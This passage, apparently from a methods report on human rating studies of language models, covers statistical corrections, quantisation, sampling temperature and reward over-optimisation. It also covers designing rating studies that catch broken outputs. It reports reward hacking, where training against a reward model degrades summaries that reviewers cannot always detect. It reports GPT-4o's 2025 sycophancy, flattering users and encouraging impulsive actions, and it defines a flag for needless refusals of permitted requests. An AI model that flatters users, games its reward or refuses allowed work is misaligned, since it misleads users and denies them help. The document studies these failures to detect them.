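A study with five criteria has five chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and the models were equally good on every criterion, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 in 23% of studies. With three pairs of models and five criteria, there are 15 tests, and the figure rises to 54%.

The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods are common corrections, and *ChiEngMixBench* (2026) applies both to its nine tests. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg is more permissive and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. Both start by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest:

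| *p*-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Holm's method goes down the list and stops at the first value above its limit, so it accepts two results here. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the last value within its limit and accepts everything up to that value, which gives three. Without a correction, the team would have reported four.

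It is best to name one main criterion before the study, test it at the usual 5% level, and treat the others as secondary, with a correction for multiple comparisons. If all five criteria matter equally, each should be tested at 1%, which raises the number of paired prompts needed to detect a gap of 0.1 from 784 to about 1,170.

### Weights in a combined score

A combined score depends on how much weight each criterion gets, and different weights can produce different winners. Suppose two models have these averages:

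| | Factuality | Completeness | Clarity | Equal weights | 60% factuality, 20% each for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Model H | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.27 | 4.20 |

H wins with equal weights, and G wins if factuality counts for 60%. If completeness and clarity share the remaining weight equally, G overtakes H when factuality's weight passes 47%. Publishing this threshold is more useful than one combined score. A team building a medical assistant can see that it should choose G, while a team that wants help with brainstorming may prefer H.

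Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence either. In HelpSteer2, correctness scores had a standard deviation of 1.27 and coherence scores 0.65, so differences in correctness would affect a simple average about twice as much. Overlapping criteria also have extra influence, as the double-counted mistake in the Facebook answer showed. Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation evens out the spread, but the results then depend on which models are in the study. Adding one very poor model widens the spread on some criteria more than others, which can change the order of the two best models.

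Another option is to calculate weights from the raters' overall scores, by finding the combination of criteria that best predicts them. This shows what raters reward, which may not be what the developer should want. In Hosking and colleagues' study, factual errors had little effect on overall scores, partly because raters missed them, so weights calculated this way would give factual accuracy too little importance.

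The team should set the weights for the criteria before it sees any scores, based on what the model is for. It will need them only if no model leads on every criterion. It can also set a minimum for criteria where a strong score elsewhere can't make up for a weak one, for example by ruling out any model with more than 2% of responses scored 1 or 2 for factuality.

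## What ratings have shown about models run outside their training regime

Researchers have seldom asked people to score a model on several criteria under conditions outside its training. They have done so for base models used as assistants and for models sampled at high temperatures. For reduced numerical precision and over-optimised models, the main human evidence comes from comparisons. For altered activations and very long conversations, most scores come from language models. Quality falls in most of these conditions, but the studies rarely show on which criteria it falls first.

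### Base models used as assistants

Lin and colleagues write that a base model typically responds to a user's question by repeating it, inventing new questions, adding background, or giving an answer that is incoherent or not very helpful.

To measure the damage, they ran the base model Llama-2-7B on just-eval-instruct, the six-criterion test described earlier. Each prompt sat in a simple template with one heading for the query and another for the answer. They also tried adding sample questions and answers to the prompt. GPT-4 gave all these scores except safety, which ChatGPT scored:

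| | Base model, question only | Base model, plain examples | Base model, instructions and three polished examples | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.05 | 3.32 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.83 | 4.33 | 4.81 | 4.83 |
| Factuality | 3.14 | 3.56 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Depth | 2.69 | 2.67 | 3.88 | 3.91 |
| Engagement | 3.09 | 3.23 | 4.65 | 4.70 |
| Safety | 1.57 | 1.97 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
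| Average length in words | 162 | 87 | 200 | 247 |

Given only the question, the base model scored 1.0 to 1.2 points below the chat version on helpfulness, clarity, factuality and depth. These scores don't identify the cause, because a model could get them by lacking knowledge, ignoring the question or drifting into nonsense.

The averages also don't show how often responses failed. A helpfulness average of 3.05 could equally come from a model whose every response is a point worse than the chat version's or from one that matches the chat version two times out of three and scores 1 the rest of the time.

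When given instructions and three polished examples instead, the same base model scored within 0.1 points of the chat version on clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and higher on helpfulness. The prompt didn't change its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the model already had most of the knowledge it needed but had lacked a cue to act as an assistant.

Plain examples raised clarity by half a point and factuality by 0.42, but depth stayed the same and the average response shrank to about half its length. The examples apparently stopped the model from rambling and also taught it to be brief.

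Lin and colleagues found further support in the models' choice of tokens, the words or parts of words that make up a model's text. For each position in the chat version's responses to 1,000 prompts, they checked which token the base model rated most likely. It matched the chat version's token 77.7% of the time, and the chat version's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The differences came mostly near the start of a response and in stylistic words such as "However". But the base model received the chat version's text up to each position, so the test shows only that it can continue a good answer that has already been started.

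The scores also don't show how often base models would fall into endless repetition, because Lin and colleagues suppressed it with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. They applied the penalty only to the base models, whose scores would probably have been lower without it.

No person scored the base model when it was given only the question. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of responses, but only from finished models and base models given the polished examples, and they called more than 70% of the pairs ties. In the small human evaluation in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, the gaps on fluency and relevance were about as large as those in GPT-4's scores. This is somewhat reassuring, although the set-up and criteria were different.

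### Reduced numerical precision

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits than it had in training, so that it needs less memory. This is called quantisation. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Δ = (largest weight, ignoring sign) / (2^(*N*−1) − 1),

where *N* is the number of bits per weight. With 8 bits there are 127 steps on either side of zero, and with 4 bits only 7. If the largest weight is 0.7, the 4-bit step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits, the same weights become about 0.259 and 0.039. Better methods give each small group of weights its own step, which reduces the error.

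Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested how quantization affects Command R+, Cohere's 103-billion-weight model, in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*. In Japanese, the 4-bit version scored 1.7% lower than the 16-bit original on automatic tests, but 16.0% lower in human judgement. They conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage.

The human figure doesn't come from ratings on a scale. Native-level speakers saw a prompt and two responses in random order, one from the original and one from the compressed model. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and then said which they preferred, with encouragement to avoid ties. Marchisio and colleagues report only the preferences. These are the percentages of comparisons that the compressed model won, where 50% means no difference:

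| Language | 8-bit, hard prompts | 4-bit, hard prompts | 8-bit, easier prompts | 4-bit, easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 46.3 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 45.3 |
| Spanish | 50.3 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| Japanese | 53.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 | 51.3 |
| Korean | 44.0 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| English | 48.0 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 45.0 |

The 16.0% drop is the Japanese result for 4 bits on hard prompts. It corresponds to a win rate of 42%, which is 8 points, or 16%, below 50%. With 150 prompts and no ties, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 8 points, or 16 on the paper's scale, so the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 32%. Ties would narrow this range, but Marchisio and colleagues don't say how many there were.

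In other Japanese comparisons, however, the raters preferred the 8-bit version to the original on both sets of prompts, by 7.4% and 12.0% on the paper's scale, and slightly preferred the 4-bit version on the easier set. Compression may occasionally help, but noise is a simpler explanation. The study included 30 such comparisons across three kinds of compression. Only two, French and Japanese with 4 bits on hard prompts, reached the 8-point margin, and one or two would do so by chance if compression made no difference.

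On hard prompts, the 4-bit version lost in all five languages, with an average win rate of 45.1%. Treating the 750 comparisons as independent gives a margin of error of 3.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The real margin is somewhat wider, because every language used translations of the same 150 prompts. On the easier prompts, the 4-bit version averaged 47.4%. The 8-bit version averaged 48.5% on hard prompts and 50.1% on easier ones, too close to 50% to show any damage. The data don't establish that the damage is greater in Japanese than in other languages.

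The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that people found ten times as much damage as the automatic tests did. The 1.7% is a fall in test scores, while the 16.0% reflects how often people preferred the original. If compression made every response very slightly worse and raters always noticed, the compressed model would lose every comparison, a drop of 100% on the preference scale. The automatic average also hides large differences between tasks. In Japanese, the 4-bit version's score fell 7.9% on mathematics but rose 2.6% on translation from English.

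GPT-4's judgments of the same pairs showed a 15.3% drop for Japanese on hard prompts, almost exactly the human figure. They showed the same drop on the easier prompts, where people had found a 2.6% gain. Agreement on one result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for human raters.

The unreported five-point scores might have helped show how large the drop was. But they would not have shown whether compression made the responses less accurate, less clear or simply less pleasant to read, unless raters had scored those qualities separately.

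### High sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then draws one at random. The temperature *T* changes the odds before the draw. Each probability *p*ᵢ becomes

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Higher temperatures even them out, which makes the text more varied but also makes unsuitable words more likely. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that explains a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. The model gives the word "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1, but only 34.4% at temperature 3.

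To limit the damage, a program can exclude unlikely tokens from the draw. The common top-p method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Nguyen and colleagues propose min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cut-off is 4.5% when the top token has a probability of 90%, and 1% when it has a probability of 20%. The cut-off therefore falls as the top token becomes less likely, which keeps more tokens in the draw when many words would do.

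Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on people recruited through Prolific. After they excluded 16 who failed attention checks or similar tests, 54 remained. Llama 3 70B wrote three stories for each combination of method, temperature and setting, and every participant scored each set of three from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. These are the averages at the more permissive settings (0.9 for top-p and 0.05 for min-p):

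| | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, temperature 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| Quality, temperature 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| Quality, temperature 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| Diversity, temperature 1 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| Diversity, temperature 2 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| Diversity, temperature 3 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Quality ratings changed more than diversity ratings as temperature rose. With plain sampling, quality was nearly the same at temperatures 1 and 2, then fell by a full point at temperature 3. Diversity fell by only 0.23 over the whole range, but it should have risen, since a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random.

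A halo effect may explain this. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers gave low diversity scores to varied sets of responses if the responses were poor. To reduce the effect, the researchers had workers score the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity.

The scores at temperature 3 are surprisingly high, given that sampling at that temperature can make text incoherent. In the same paper, a smaller model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.89% on a four-option science test with plain sampling at temperature 3. Guessing would get about 25%, so most of that model's responses can't have contained a usable answer. The averages alone don't show whether the stories held together better because they came from a larger model or the raters were generous.

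#### The dispute over the ratings

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p consistently beat top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the published data and disagreed. They found that the original paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, and had pooled all the settings into one statistical test. One of these settings was a top-p of 0.1, which leaves so few tokens to choose from that the three stories were probably almost identical. Its average diversity scores were between 1.83 and 2.40, and its quality scores were also low, which pulled down top-p's overall average.

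Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests at the permissive settings, comparing min-p with each of the other methods on both criteria at three temperatures. Five tests favoured min-p with a *p*-value below 0.05. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, only min-p's lead in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. Holm's method, described in the previous section, gives the same result. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, min-p's lead in diversity over top-p at temperature 1 would also be significant.

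Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and a test that misses significance doesn't prove that two methods are equal. But the 12 results aren't independent, because the same people judged the same few stories. Neither analysis accounts for how much the ratings might change with different stories. With 54 raters per set, the margins of error apply to how people felt about three particular stories, not to how well a method writes in general.

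The scores for plain sampling give a rough measure of that luck. Plain sampling has no cut-off to adjust, but participants scored it twice at each temperature, once alongside the other methods' strict settings and once alongside their permissive ones. At temperature 1, it averaged 7.55 and 7.96 for quality, and 7.08 and 7.66 for diversity. The sampling was the same both times, so the gaps must have come from different stories or from contrast with the neighbouring sets. Most of min-p's leads in the table are smaller than these gaps.

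In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their results table and ran another human study. They replaced the short texts with one complete story, gave participants 45 minutes instead of 30, chose less extreme settings and wrote a new rubric. They also applied the temperature before removing unlikely tokens. The first study had used the reverse order, which protects the text from much of the effect of a high temperature.

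Nguyen and colleagues say the new study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues say it weakened them, and that one min-p average printed as 7.80 should have been 5.80. In their reading, min-p led only in conditions where every method scored worse than at lower temperatures or other settings. Both sides could be partly right, because min-p may limit the loss of quality at high temperatures without making them a better choice than temperature 1. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data are weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures.

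*Min-k Sampling* describes a method that chooses which tokens to keep regardless of the temperature, and reports better text in a human evaluation and stable performance at extreme temperatures.

Very low temperatures can also cause breakdowns. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, which can trap it in a loop. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 models on questions about supplied documents and scored the answers with a program instead of human raters. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but endless loops were up to 48 times as common as at temperature 1. Accuracy scores count a loop as just another wrong answer, so a team would have to count loops separately to notice them.

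### Training too hard for a reward

Training against a reward model can push a chat model towards responses unlike any of the human-rated ones the reward model learned from. The reward model is then working outside its own training regime, and its scores for those responses may be unreliable.

Stiennon and colleagues showed this with people in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained their summarising model to maximise

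reward − β × log( *P*(summary, new model) / *P*(summary, original model) ),

where *P* is the probability that each model gives the summary. The second term is a penalty for writing summaries that the original model would have found unlikely. A small β lets the new model move far from the original in pursuit of reward.

After moderate training, the best model's summaries received the top overall score of 7 from raters 45% of the time, compared with 20% before the training and 23% for human-written reference summaries. Its scores for accuracy, coherence and coverage also rose, with coverage improving the most.

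The researchers then trained further versions with weaker penalties and had people compare their summaries with the reference summaries. As training went further, people liked the summaries better at first. Then their preference fell, while the reward model kept predicting that it would rise. One over-trained summary, of a post about putting off gymnastics, had misspelt words, a run of question marks and a crude demand at the end.

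The published curve for these versions shows only preferences. The gymnastics summary still covered part of the post's subject, so coverage might have declined later than coherence. Separate scores for coverage and coherence could have tested that.

Later work mapped the curve in more detail, but without people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of *n* responses. The large model's score for the winners followed

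*R*(*d*) = *d* (α − β*d*),

where *d* measures the distance from the original model (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), and α and β are here constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at *d* = α/β. On this curve, going twice as far as the best point cancels the whole gain.

People can catch this failure only if they can tell that the responses are worse. The judges in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, described under factuality, often could not. When people can't tell, human ratings can rise along with the reward even though the answers are no better. A team can guard against this by including questions with known answers.

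### Altered internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a vector *v*, scaled by a strength *s*, to the activations *h*:

*h* becomes *h* + *s* × *v*.

If *v* corresponds to a concept such as a bridge, the model starts to mention bridges. When *s* is too large, the activations no longer resemble any the model produced in training, and the text tends to become repetitive or incoherent.

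*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a test for methods of this kind. A language model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The total is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*),

which counts as 0 if any of the three scores is 0. A response that only repeats the word "bridge" might score 2, 0 and 0. An ordinary average would give it 0.67, while the harmonic mean gives it nothing. This suits a test in which a broken response can still score full marks on one criterion. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt did better than every method that altered activations.

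The test provides less evidence about when models break, because the researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half of the prompts and then reported results on the other half. A study of breakdown would have to report all three scores at every strength. For example, if fluency fell only after instruction-following had collapsed, a team that monitored fluency alone would notice the damage too late.

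*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used the same technique to strengthen or weaken traits such as flattery, and a language model again scored the responses. Suppressing a trait this way could also lower accuracy on a general knowledge test, which a score for the trait alone would not show. Neither study provides human scores for clarity, factuality and helpfulness at increasing strengths, so it is unclear how much of the damage ordinary readers would notice.

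### Very long conversations

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) found almost no decline in response quality during simulated conversations with GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, although users often complain that chat models get worse as a conversation goes on. They gave each model 12 facts or rules to remember, then sent up to 200 messages, each with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text. After each message, the model had to summarise the conversation or answer a question that depended on the facts. A language model gave each response a single score from 1 to 10 for coherence and correctness.

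Neither GPT-4o nor the DeepSeek model forgot a fact. GPT-4o scored 10 throughout, until the researchers stopped after 142 turns. The DeepSeek model completed all 200 turns, mostly with scores of 8 or 9.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If a summary restates the 12 facts, the model can copy them from its own previous response, so it may never have had to search far back. Because 10 is the maximum score, a 10 on every turn can also hide a small decline. The grader combined coherence with correctness, so the scores don't show whether one of them declined in DeepSeek's responses.

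In Roig's tests on long documents, however, models invented more answers as the text grew longer. Some questions asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. With about 32,000 tokens of text, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other leading models did so 5 to 7% of the time. The rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. Roig tested only 11 of the 35 models at 200,000 tokens, and all of them exceeded 10%. Answering questions about documents differs from conversation, but the comparison suggests that a model can remember facts it keeps repeating and still become less reliable about everything else.

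The best evidence on real conversations comes from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026). Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the next response in conversations from two public collections, with different amounts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each response with one written from the full history, on quality and on whether it stayed on topic.

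Shortening the conversation history often did no harm. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary made responses about 25% shorter and often better. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly, but responses stayed on topic about as well. Removing the entire history made responses much worse.

A model's earlier replies can cause mistakes in later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP to group data, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote correct code. A single example like this doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

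The history in the main experiment also came from the original conversations, so the models were mostly building on other models' replies. When the history contained each model's own replies instead, leaving those replies out often made little difference to quality.

These comparisons show which history leads to the better response at a given turn, but not whether responses at turn 20 are worse than those at turn 2. That would require absolute ratings of early and late responses to requests of similar difficulty. The only such ratings in Ma and Liu come from a model and are for an artificial task, and people did not rate early and late responses on separate criteria in either study.

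## Designing a rating study to catch broken responses

Most studies in the previous section report averages, which seldom show how often a model broke or why. To find out, a team has to run the model with and without the suspected cause, and both score the responses and count the failures.

### Comparing the model with itself

The team first writes down the condition it suspects, such as "Rounding this model's weights from 16 bits to 4 makes it produce more broken responses." A complaint that the model "has got worse" is too vague to test, because the team can't switch it on and off. The team then runs every prompt through the model twice, once in its normal state (the baseline) and once under the condition, keeping the prompt template, sampling temperature, software and hardware the same.

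Even two normal responses to the same prompt differ if the model draws words at random. Running the baseline twice shows how large these chance differences are.

Next, the team strengthens the condition in steps. If failures become more common at each step, the condition is probably causing them. One step should be stronger than anything users will get, so the team can see what failure looks like for this model.

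Suppose a study has 800 prompts and four versions of a model, at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits. Four groups of raters each see every prompt once. The first group gets prompts 1 to 200 at 16 bits, 201 to 400 at 8 bits, 401 to 600 at 4 bits and the rest at 3 bits. The other groups get the versions shifted by one, two or three places. Each group scores every version equally often, so differences in how severely the groups score cancel out. Raters see the responses in random order and don't know that the study is about rounding. Ordinary comparisons have raters score two responses to a prompt in sequence by default, but that works badly here because gibberish can cause a strong contrast effect.

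The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Precision | Average helpfulness, all responses | Average helpfulness, usable responses | Broken responses out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 4.43 | 4.50 | 16 |
| 3 bits | 3.40 | 4.20 | 200 |

At 4 bits, the model works normally 98% of the time and gives broken responses the other 2%. A developer might be able to detect those responses and generate them again. At 3 bits, a quarter of the responses are broken and the usable ones are worse too, so regenerating the broken ones wouldn't be enough.

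### Why averages miss rare failures

The average at 4 bits hardly moves. Sixteen responses fall from 4.5 to 1 and lose 3.5 points each, which lowers the mean by 16 × 3.5 / 800, or 0.07. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

0.9 × √(2/800) = 0.045.

The fall is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the differences are analysed prompt by prompt and have a standard deviation of 1, the fall is about 2 standard errors, which is still borderline.

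The count of broken responses, 16 against none, leaves much less doubt. If rounding made no difference, each failure would be equally likely to come from either version, and the chance that all 16 would come from the same version is 2 × (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 33,000. By the same calculation, six failures against none would happen by chance 3% of the time, and five against none 6%. Two or three failures are too few to show that the condition caused them, even if they all come from one version.

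A failure also has to occur in the sample before anyone can count it. If a share *p* of responses fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs once in 100 responses, a study needs 299 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one example of it. With 100 prompts, the chance is 63%. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 responses, a 95% chance requires 2,995 prompts.

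These figures assume that raters notice every failure. If they catch only 80% of failures, a 1% failure rate looks like 0.8%, and the study needs 373 prompts instead of 299. The formula also assumes that each prompt has the same independent chance of failing. If the model fails only on Japanese prompts, testing a thousand English prompts will not reveal the problem.

Rating thousands of responses on every criterion is expensive, but finding the broken ones can cost less. A program can check every response for empty text, repeated passages and unexpected alphabets. Raters can then answer a few yes/no questions about a large sample and score a smaller sample on all the criteria.

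### Failure flags

The yes/no questions, or flags, sit beside the graded scores. Six cover most of the failures described so far:

| Flag | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A sentence or passage recurs for no reason | A refrain or a closing summary |
| Wrong language | Some text is in a language or alphabet the request doesn't call for | Names, quotations and translations the user wanted |
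| Cut off | The text stops before it is finished, or there is no text | A short but complete answer |
| Unrelated | A passage has nothing to do with the prompt or makes no sense | An attempt to answer that misunderstands the prompt |
| Contradicts itself | Two of its statements can't both be true | It openly corrects itself or describes opposing views |
| Needless refusal | It declines a request that the study's written policy allows | It admits that it lacks the necessary information |

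Empty responses do occur in practice. OpenAI (2024) reported that a bug gave ChatGPT users empty responses during an outage on June 17, 2024.

Raters also need a box for "something else is wrong", with space to describe it, because a new fault may not fit any of the flags. They should read to the end and answer the flags before scoring anything. The scoring rule is then as follows:

- If the rater sets the flag for repetition, wrong language, cut off, unrelated or something else, they also answer whether the user could still use the response for what they asked.
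- If the user could, the response is degraded. The rater scores every criterion as usual.
- If the user couldn't, the response is broken. It gets a 1 for helpfulness, and the rater leaves the other criteria blank.
- A self-contradiction or needless refusal doesn't make a response broken. The rater scores every criterion as usual, and the team counts these flags separately.
- A second rater checks every response that the first calls broken, and a third settles any disagreement.

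For example, a chicken recipe with one stray Thai word gets the wrong-language flag, but a cook can still follow it, so it is degraded. A recipe that ends at "Heat the oven to" is broken.

As with "not applicable" scores, blanks can make a damaged model look better, because its averages leave out the prompts where it broke. For factuality, clarity and the other criteria left blank for broken responses, the team should compare the two versions only on prompts where neither broke. It should also report the share of broken responses beside every average.

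### Testing the raters with damaged responses

If a study finds no broken responses, the model may have produced none, or the raters may have been inattentive. The team can check by including responses it has deliberately damaged and seeing whether raters flag them.

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), Ji, Graham and colleagues hid a bad chatbot among ordinary ones. Each worker on Mechanical Turk held six conversations, five with ordinary models and one with the bad model, and rated each on seven criteria from 0 to 100. The bad model ignored what the worker wrote and gave a random response from old dialogues, in which the researchers had replaced a run of words with words from another dialogue. The researchers dropped workers whose scores for the bad model weren't significantly lower than their scores for the others.

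Between 56% and 70% of workers passed, depending on the run. When the researchers repeated the whole study with new data, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.969 with the first set. Speed would have been a poor test, since workers who failed took slightly longer per conversation on average than those who passed.

Ji and colleagues argue against relying only on known good items, because a worker who gives everything a high score would pass. Good items still help catch workers who give everything a low score. *SOMOS* (2022), a collection of synthetic speech ratings, included recordings of real speakers. Very low scores for those recordings were one of several signs of careless work, and these checks flagged half of the ratings from the United States as potentially unreliable.

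An entry test can use known pairs as well. Smith and colleagues required workers to pick the clearly better reply in each of four pairs and allowed them two attempts. A worker who guessed would pass about one time in eight, so a test this short needs further checks during the study.

Workers who can spot damaged text may still judge quality poorly. Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, tested workers by using repeated translations and translations with randomly replaced words for about a fifth of the items. In the text version, 42 of 225 workers passed, and in the audio version, 48 of 242 did. The workers who passed still ranked a human translation below every machine translation. They apparently preferred literal translations that stayed close to the reference.

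Deliberate damage to responses should resemble the failure being studied. For the rounding study, the team can take good responses and repeat a paragraph, switch language halfway through, remove the ending or insert a passage from another response. Half of the faults should come near the end, to catch raters who stop reading early. Some should be slight, such as a single foreign word, to show how small a fault raters notice.

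If each rater scores 200 responses, 10 severely damaged ones and 10 good ones are enough for a rough check. The team might require raters to catch at least 8 of the 10 damaged responses. A rater who catches 90% of such faults passes 93% of the time, while one who catches half passes about 5% of the time. The team should also disqualify raters who flag too many of the good responses. It then needs a second set of controls to estimate how many failures the remaining raters catch, because results from the set used to select them tend to overstate this.

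### Failures that one response cannot reveal

Some failures are visible only across many responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and other creatures often in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A rater looking at a single response would have had no reason to mark it down for mentioning a goblin.

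OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A random sample of 800 responses would contain only about 20 from the Nerdy personality. Detecting habits like this requires word counts over many thousands of responses, broken down by model version and setting.

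Other failures need their own designs:

| Failure | Design |
|---|---|
| Loss of variety | Generate ten responses to each prompt and have raters judge how much the set varies |
| Drift across a conversation | Ask the same question at turn 2 of one conversation and turn 20 of another |
| Flattery | Send the same question with the user stating opposite opinions, and check whether the verdict changes |
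| Intermittent faults | Run each prompt ten times and count the broken responses |

For loss of variety, raters should score quality first, to limit the halo effect described earlier.

Questions that test for drift should make sense without the earlier conversation, so that raters see only the question and the response and don't know which turn the response came from. A separate set of questions should depend on facts from the start of the conversation, to test whether the model still uses them.

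Long sessions can also trigger processes that short ones don't. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, summarises a conversation that has become too long and continues from the summary. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account of the Codex team's investigation, reports that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew. A drift study should therefore include sessions long enough to trigger summarisation.

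### Testing the procedure on deployed systems

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving users nonsense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The calculation went wrong only on certain configurations of graphics chips. OpenAI began investigating because of reports and announced seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. Its write-up doesn't describe any earlier tests.

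Raters would easily have caught these responses with the "unrelated" flag, but only if the team had generated them on the affected chips. Gizmodo quoted a user who noticed that responses would begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense", so raters would also have had to read past the opening.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a much harder case. It made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists extensive testing before the release. The company ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in a comparison with the old version.

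The automatic tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company decided to trust the users' positive response over the experts' unease and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday.

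None of the six flags would have caught this sycophancy, and graded scores might have favoured the update, since people often like agreement. OpenAI believes that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes contributed to it. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Asking the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, would have had a better chance of exposing the fault, especially if the raters weren't the people being flattered.

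OpenAI also found that several changes each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. A team should therefore test the exact combination it plans to release, as well as each change separately.

In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains them in detail:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault first affected about 0.8% of requests. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.
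- From August 25, a wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit. A user who wrote in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the response.
- Another change that week exposed a bug in software from outside the company. The program that selects tokens sometimes discarded the most likely one. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and early release to small groups. These methods missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final answer can give full credit to a response with a Thai greeting in the middle, but a rater who can flag text in the wrong language would probably notice it.

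Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's status report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

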